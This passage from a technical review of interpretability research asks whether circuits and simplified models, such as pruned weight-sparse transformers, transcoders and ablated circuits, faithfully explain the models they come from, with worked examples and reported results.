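### Keeping the dense model's connections

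It is possible to make a dense model sparse while staying closer to its original weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated each weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 model, keeping about a third as many nonzero numbers as the original matrices contained. They compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start:

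| Model | Training text used (tokens) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors taken from GPT-2 | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Same factors, nonzero values adjusted | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

The adjustment couldn't add connections, so the pattern of connections came entirely from the dense model. With that pattern, the adjustment matched sparse pretraining using less than 1 percent of the text, which suggests that the dense weights already contained much of what a sparse model needs. But the values had to change enough to recover 0.46 nats, and changing values alone can shift computation from one path to another, as in the two-path network. The sparsity was also mild compared with keeping only one weight in a thousand.

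On two of four tasks, circuits from the adjusted model and the sparse-pretrained one needed similar numbers of connections. On the other two, removing the sparse-pretrained model's circuit barely hurt performance or even improved it, while removing the adjusted model's circuits hurt performance on all four. Factors taken from GPT-2's own weights therefore look like a better starting point for explaining GPT-2 than a separately trained sparse model. The unadjusted factors would be the safest evidence if their loss were lower.

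### How to test for a shared mechanism

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines what it means for two networks to use the same mechanism. The researcher chooses a set of changes to the input, such as replacing the background of a photograph. Two networks are mechanistically similar if their losses are unaffected by the same changes in that set.

They connect this to the geometry of the loss. Take two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and move in a straight line from one to the other:

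θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t going from 0 to 1

The straight line between two networks' weights has a barrier if the loss at some point on it is higher than the matching weighted average of the losses at its ends. Lubana and colleagues argue that a barrier means the networks use different mechanisms, provided it remains after reordering the neurons, which changes a network's weights but not its function. In one experiment, they added a small box to photographs, whose position revealed the label. A network trained with the boxes relied on them, unlike one trained without them. The straight line between these two networks had a barrier, although the researchers easily found curved paths without one.

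The absence of a barrier is less informative, as the two-path network shows. It first used the text (a = 4, b = 0) and, after retraining, the label (a = 0, b = 4). The sum of the weights is 4 everywhere on the line between them:

| Position on the line | a | b | Loss on ordinary documents | Loss on mislabelled documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Halfway | 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.693 |
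| Retrained network | 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

The loss on ordinary documents is flat along the path between the two networks, so there is no barrier, but the networks rely on different information. This difference appears only when the researcher also measures the loss on changed inputs. Lubana and colleagues use a stricter test that requires low loss along the path on every changed version of the data.

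They also note that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a network connected to the original by a straight line of low loss. It can also fail to stop the network from relying on a misleading cue. Retraining therefore doesn't automatically build a new mechanism. But penalizing edges or weights pushes much harder against the old mechanism, so this finding may not carry over to sparse training.

Their definition is also fairly coarse. It would count the two addition networks as similar if both relied on the digits in the same way, even though only one spread the information over every position. Transferring a circuit from one network to another requires a finer comparison of which parts carry the information.

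Researchers have run only some of these tests on constrained models. The long-list attack on dense models tests a single change to the input, and the comparison of heads and edges in GPT-2 tests which parts matter. Lubana and colleagues tested paths between image classifiers that had no bottleneck. The same test would suit the sparse-attention GPT-2 because its weight matrices have the same shapes as the original's. A researcher could move gradually from one set of weights to the other, first with the gates open and then with them active, and measure the loss on ordinary and altered text. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch usually has a different width from its dense counterpart, so no straight line connects their weights, and bridges or changes to the input are more practical tests.

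## Are explanations read from a constrained or simplified model faithful?

If people use a constrained model in its own right, an explanation only has to be true of that model, not of the original. The explanation still has to account for leakage. For example, it is false to say that a model classifies birds by wing colour if its wing-colour score also encodes leg colour. If researchers instead use the constrained model as a stand-in for another model, similar outputs are not enough, and the two must share a mechanism.

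Work on sparse models often needs both kinds of faithfulness. A circuit pruned from one of Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models can help explain an ordinary model only if it accurately describes the sparse model and the sparse model works like the ordinary one. The bridges described earlier address the second condition, but the first can fail too.

A constrained model is not always simpler to explain. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that circuits took up 22.8 percent of the weights in the dense vision transformer and a slightly larger share of the surviving weights in pruned ones. The circuits in the pruned models still contained fewer weights in total, because fewer weights had survived.

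### Replicating the small circuits

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested whether pruned circuits are true of the sparse models they come from. Drori trained two-layer transformers on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and the other three kept 1 weight in 64, 200 or 500. Pruning then looked for small circuits for three tasks:

- **Pronouns:** continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he".
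- **Indirect objects:** continue "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "her".
- **Questions:** end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The pruning method learns an on-off switch for every node by minimizing a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero rather than to their average values because this usually gave much smaller circuits.

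The main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the questions task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret. In one of them, a node was positive when the first name was female and lowered the score for "him".

### A circuit for a nonsense task

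Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Stories don't follow this rule, so learning it would not have helped the model predict them. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 nats, which means the circuit typically gave the correct word a probability of about 95 percent. The original pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

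The search can choose from far more circuits than there are possible rules for the task. The task uses only ten names, so a rule that assigns each name to one of two words takes at most 10 bits to specify. If a model has 10,000 nodes, there are about 2²⁹¹ ways to choose 30 of them, so the choice can carry 291 bits. Even a choice of 10 nodes can carry 111 bits. Most of these circuits would do nothing useful, but the search needs to find only one that works.

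The nonsense circuit probably relied on real knowledge of which names are male and female, but pruning still had to build the link from gender to the next word, which is part of what a circuit is supposed to explain. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the trained model made the real task easier to solve. It also suggests that a nonsense task of the same form could be a useful baseline for other circuits.

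### Different attention, different roles

Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the model. In the original model, one attention head attended mainly to the name when predicting a pronoun. Pruning removed the parts that direct this head's attention, so in the circuit it averaged over all words equally. This still worked because the remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. According to Drori, the original model could not have used this method. The circuit and the model would probably also behave differently on longer prompts, where a uniform average dilutes the name.

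Individual nodes changed their roles as well:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the unpruned sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, indirect objects | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, indirect objects | Final activation shows the first name's gender | Final activation doesn't depend on the first name |
| Layer 1 MLP output, questions | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Doesn't show whether the sentence was a question |

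In the last two rows, someone could describe the node's role in the circuit correctly and still be wrong about its role in the model.

### A hundred pruning runs

The most serious mismatch appeared on new prompts. For the indirect-object task, Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Two rules give the right answer on all such sentences:

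- Match the gender of the first name.
- Choose the opposite gender to the second name.

If both names are male, the first rule correctly gives "him" and the second gives "her". When the choice was only between "him" and "her", the unpruned model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89 percent for opposite-gender names and 81 percent for same-gender names. A model that used only the second rule would have scored close to zero on the same-gender sentences, so the unpruned model must have relied mainly on the first name.

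Drori ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15 nats. On same-gender sentences, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while others did much better. The circuits that failed used the second rule, even though the original model used the first. Runs with the same settings therefore gave contradictory explanations of one model, and the loss on familiar sentences could not be used to tell which to believe.

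The earlier two-path network had to be retrained to move the computation to another path, but here the choice of nodes was enough, with the weights frozen.

### How LayerNorm helps a pruned circuit

LayerNorm's rescaling, which helps a model compensate for a deleted attention head, also makes it easier for a few nodes to replace many. Suppose eight nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favors the right word, for a total of 4, and the residual stream has a size of 20. LayerNorm divides by that size, which leaves a signal of 0.2. If a pruned circuit keeps only two of the eight nodes, their total is 1. But pruning also removes most of the other activity, and if the stream's size falls to 2, the signal becomes 0.5, more than twice as strong as in the full model.

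Drori found that pruning did shrink the residual stream before the final LayerNorm. To remove this advantage, Drori froze the scales, so LayerNorm in the pruned circuit divided by the sizes recorded from the full model. The signal in the example would then be 1/20, or 0.05, a quarter of its original strength. As expected, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Freezing the scales didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. It improved performance on same-gender sentences for a model of width 3,072 but worsened it for one of width 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, so lucky or unlucky settings could explain the difference.

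### What Drori's tests do not show

Drori attributes the results to the pruning algorithm and says they provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. A sparse model may well have simple circuits that a better search would find.

The tests also don't show that the published circuits of Gao and colleagues are wrong. Those circuits came from larger models, and switched-off nodes were set to their average values instead of zero. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. A commenter on Drori's post reported that zeroing usually gave larger circuits than averages in their experiments, so the effect of this choice seems to depend on the setup.

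Gao and colleagues check that removing a circuit ruins performance. This is useful evidence that the circuit's nodes matter, but it can't establish what they do, because a node's role might change during pruning while the full model still depends on its original role. They also adjust the scale and offset of the pruned circuit's final scores, and say it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

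### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Simplifications other than pruning can also fail on new inputs. In the bracket-matching experiment described earlier, Friedman and colleagues simplified a head's keys and queries without searching for good task performance. They either kept only the strongest few directions or replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical vectors. Both versions matched the original less well on new patterns than on familiar ones.

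The sequences had 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and the model had to choose the right closing bracket at least 10 positions after the opening one. The original model's accuracy was 100 percent on familiar patterns, nearly 100 percent on new patterns of the same depth, and about 75 percent on deeper nesting.

The model appears to calculate the nesting depth at each position and then attend to the most recent unmatched bracket. The simplified vectors captured coarse features, such as whether a depth was odd or even, which often suffice on familiar sequences. They lost finer distinctions that the model needed on unfamiliar ones.

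A simplified model can also do better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the model behaved almost the same on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still made errors because it also attended to other brackets. Someone who studied only the simplified version would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

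The researchers then trained larger models to predict the next character of Java code and tested them on other programming languages. They reduced one head at a time from 64 dimensions to 16 and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases that the original model got right. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one head, which seemed to copy repeated text, lowered agreement to 75 percent on Java and as little as 61 percent on an unfamiliar language. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

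These models were small, and fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of the gaps. But the tests simplified only one part of a model at a time, and simplifying a whole circuit could widen the gaps.

### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A replacement can match a layer's outputs without matching how the layer computes them. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so two neurons per input are enough:

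|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this layer using as few active features as possible. On varied data, it learned almost exactly these two features for each input. Then he made one data point appear repeatedly:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

When p made up just 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned a feature for that point alone:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here λ and b are learned numbers. The original network processes p like any other input, but the transcoder can memorize p and use one active feature instead of three.

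With λ = 1 and b = 2, the dot product for the input p is 3, so the feature correctly outputs 1 × p. If the first input drops to 0.5, the true output is (0.5, 1, 1, 0, …). But the dot product is then 2.5, so the transcoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, …) if no other feature becomes active. The transcoder changes the first three outputs together, even though each output in the original network depends only on its own input.

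Olah partly fixed this problem by comparing these responses directly. The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalizing differences between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's removed the memorized feature, although a few other features remained slightly distorted. The penalty might also fall without making the transcoder more faithful, if the transcoder uses features that are barely active but have large weights. A perfect match may not be desirable, because superposition should add small, irrelevant responses to a real layer's Jacobian. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and it doesn't show how common the problem is in language models.

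An ordinary transcoder can depart only so far from the original model's computation, because it must reproduce the output of one layer at a time. A cross-layer transcoder can depart further, since its features can also write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network whose first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and whose second layer checks whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced the network's answers but computed them in a single step, leaving out the intermediate step the network used. Its features recognized whole combinations of inputs, much as a lookup table would. The penalty for active features encouraged this, because an active feature could write to another layer with little added penalty.

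### What should replace a removed part?

One way to test an explanation is to remove everything it says is irrelevant and see whether the model still works. But the researcher has to put some value in place of each removed part, and different values test different claims:

| Replacement | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Whether the model can do without the part altogether | Zero may be an abnormal value |
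| Average activation | Whether the part's variation matters | Real activations may never be close to the average |
| Activation from another input | Whether the part's information about this input matters | Information shared by all the inputs remains |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose another ablation value, the constant that gives the lowest loss. They report that it produces smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. Drori's results suggest that small size and low loss aren't enough to show that a circuit is faithful, because the nonsense circuit was also fairly small and had a very low loss.

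The choice of method can change how faithful a circuit appears. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit for the full indirect-object task. Given a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The original study had found that the circuit preserved 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100 percent or below zero. Scores also varied between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points.

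Even the order of averaging and dividing mattered. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the margins first and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85 percent. Dividing for each prompt first and then averaging the percentages gives (75 + 500)/2, or 288 percent.

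Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights encode a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its signal with the signal from another input changes nothing. Both results are correct, because the connection belongs in the circuit only if the circuit is meant to include how the model works out the positions. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researchers also say whether they are trying to explain that step.

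### When removed parts cancel

Removing many parts at once can hide their effects. For example, a simple network for the indirect-object task might add three signals and assign "him" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−total)), so a positive total favors "him".

- Part A adds 2 if the first name is male and −2 if it is female.
- Part B adds −3 if the first name is male and 3 if it is female.
- Part C adds −3 if the second name is male and 3 if it is female.

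When the names have opposite genders, B and C always cancel. The table gives the total and the probability of "him", which is the right answer in both columns:

| Parts kept | Leo, then Mia | Leo, then Alex (both male) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 (0.88) | −4 (0.02) |
| A only | 2 (0.88) | 2 (0.88) |
| A and C | 5 (0.99) | −1 (0.27) |
| A and B | −1 (0.27) | −1 (0.27) |

If researchers test only opposite-gender sentences, A alone looks like a perfect circuit. They would conclude that the network follows the first name and should also work on same-gender sentences. The full network fails on those, because A and B together push against the first name and C dominates. Using average activations instead of zeros wouldn't help, because each part's activation averages zero when male and female names are equally common.

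Removing only some of the supposedly irrelevant parts exposes the problem, even on familiar sentences. Removing C but keeping B lowers the probability of "him" from 0.88 to 0.27. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* builds this stricter test into VPD, the method described earlier for splitting up a model's weights. The components marked as unnecessary for an input must be removable in any combination, in full or in part. Checking every combination would take too long, so VPD tests random ones and uses an adversary to search for the most damaging.

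In their model, about 205 of the roughly 10,000 active components counted as necessary at each position, on average. Keeping only those raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. For comparison, zeroing all the model's weight matrices gave 67.2. The explanation therefore holds up only against a weak adversary.

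However, an adversary that is too strong can make a correct explanation fail. Suppose a faithful circuit gives a total of 2, and 1,000 irrelevant parts add noise, half of them 0.01 each and half −0.01. Removing some of these parts at random hardly changes the total, but an adversary that removes the 500 positive ones lowers it to −3 and reverses the answer. The researchers limit this by making the adversary use the same settings across a whole batch of text, so that it can't exploit the noise in each passage separately, and they don't regard complete robustness as the goal.

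### Causal scrubbing

All these tests measure which parts matter, but an explanation also includes what each part represents. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests both. Suppose a network takes three numbers and answers "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3, and a researcher thinks that part A checks the first number. Then A should treat the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) alike, because both begin with a number greater than 3. The test replaces A's activation on one input with its activation on the other. It makes every such swap that the explanation allows, all the way back through the network, and replaces irrelevant parts' activations with those from random inputs. If the explanation is right, performance shouldn't change.

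Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. On a scale where 100 percent is normal performance and 0 percent is the loss with shuffled labels, two partial explanations scored 88 and 84 percent, and a more detailed one that combined them scored 72 percent. The score fell because each added claim allowed more swaps.

In another model, the researchers studied attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Their first explanation recovered only 35 percent of the performance. They raised this to 86 percent, largely by letting information flow along more paths. Vague explanations have an advantage in this test, because one in which everything matters allows no swaps and scores 100 percent. A score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how specific the explanation was.

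Causal scrubbing also can't separate properties that always occur together. In Drori's opposite-gender sentences, "the first name is male" and "the second name is female" are both true or both false, so swaps between those sentences can't show which one a node represents. The test can also miss parts that cancel each other out. In the three-part network, it would take the activations of B and C from the same random sentence, and on opposite-gender sentences they would still add up to zero. Redwood Research warns of a similar problem with parts that suppress a useful shortcut, and suggests that an adversary could force an explanation to mention them.

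Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. Replacing irrelevant nodes with their values on random inputs hurt the circuits much more than replacing them with averages. They argue that averages are still acceptable, because pushing a model into an unusual state should harm performance much more often than help it. That may be true for a circuit chosen in advance, but it is less convincing for one found by searching over a huge number of circuits, because the search can pick out the rare cases in which the unusual state helps.

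One of the developers of causal scrubbing later doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. The low scores were one reason the group stopped working on interpretability.

### Baselines and predictions

Two baselines can help show how much of a circuit comes from the search. One, described earlier, is the same search on a network with random weights. The other is Drori's nonsense task, which is the harder test in one respect because it uses a trained network. A trained network contains signals the search can use, such as signals for gender, that a random network may lack. A circuit could beat the random-weight baseline and still connect real signals in a way the model does not.

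Predicting failures on new inputs tests the explanation more directly. Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit described earlier to predict that an unmatched opening bracket before a list would cause their model to make an error. They put one in a code comment, and the model closed a flat list with two brackets instead of one. Drori's same-gender sentences are the same kind of test, and many of the pruned circuits failed it.

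Correct predictions still don't prove that two models work alike. One program could multiply whole numbers by repeated addition and another by long multiplication, and their answers would always match. Either explanation would be good enough for predicting what a model will do, but editing the model's weights or checking whether it carried out an intermediate step would also require comparing the internal steps.
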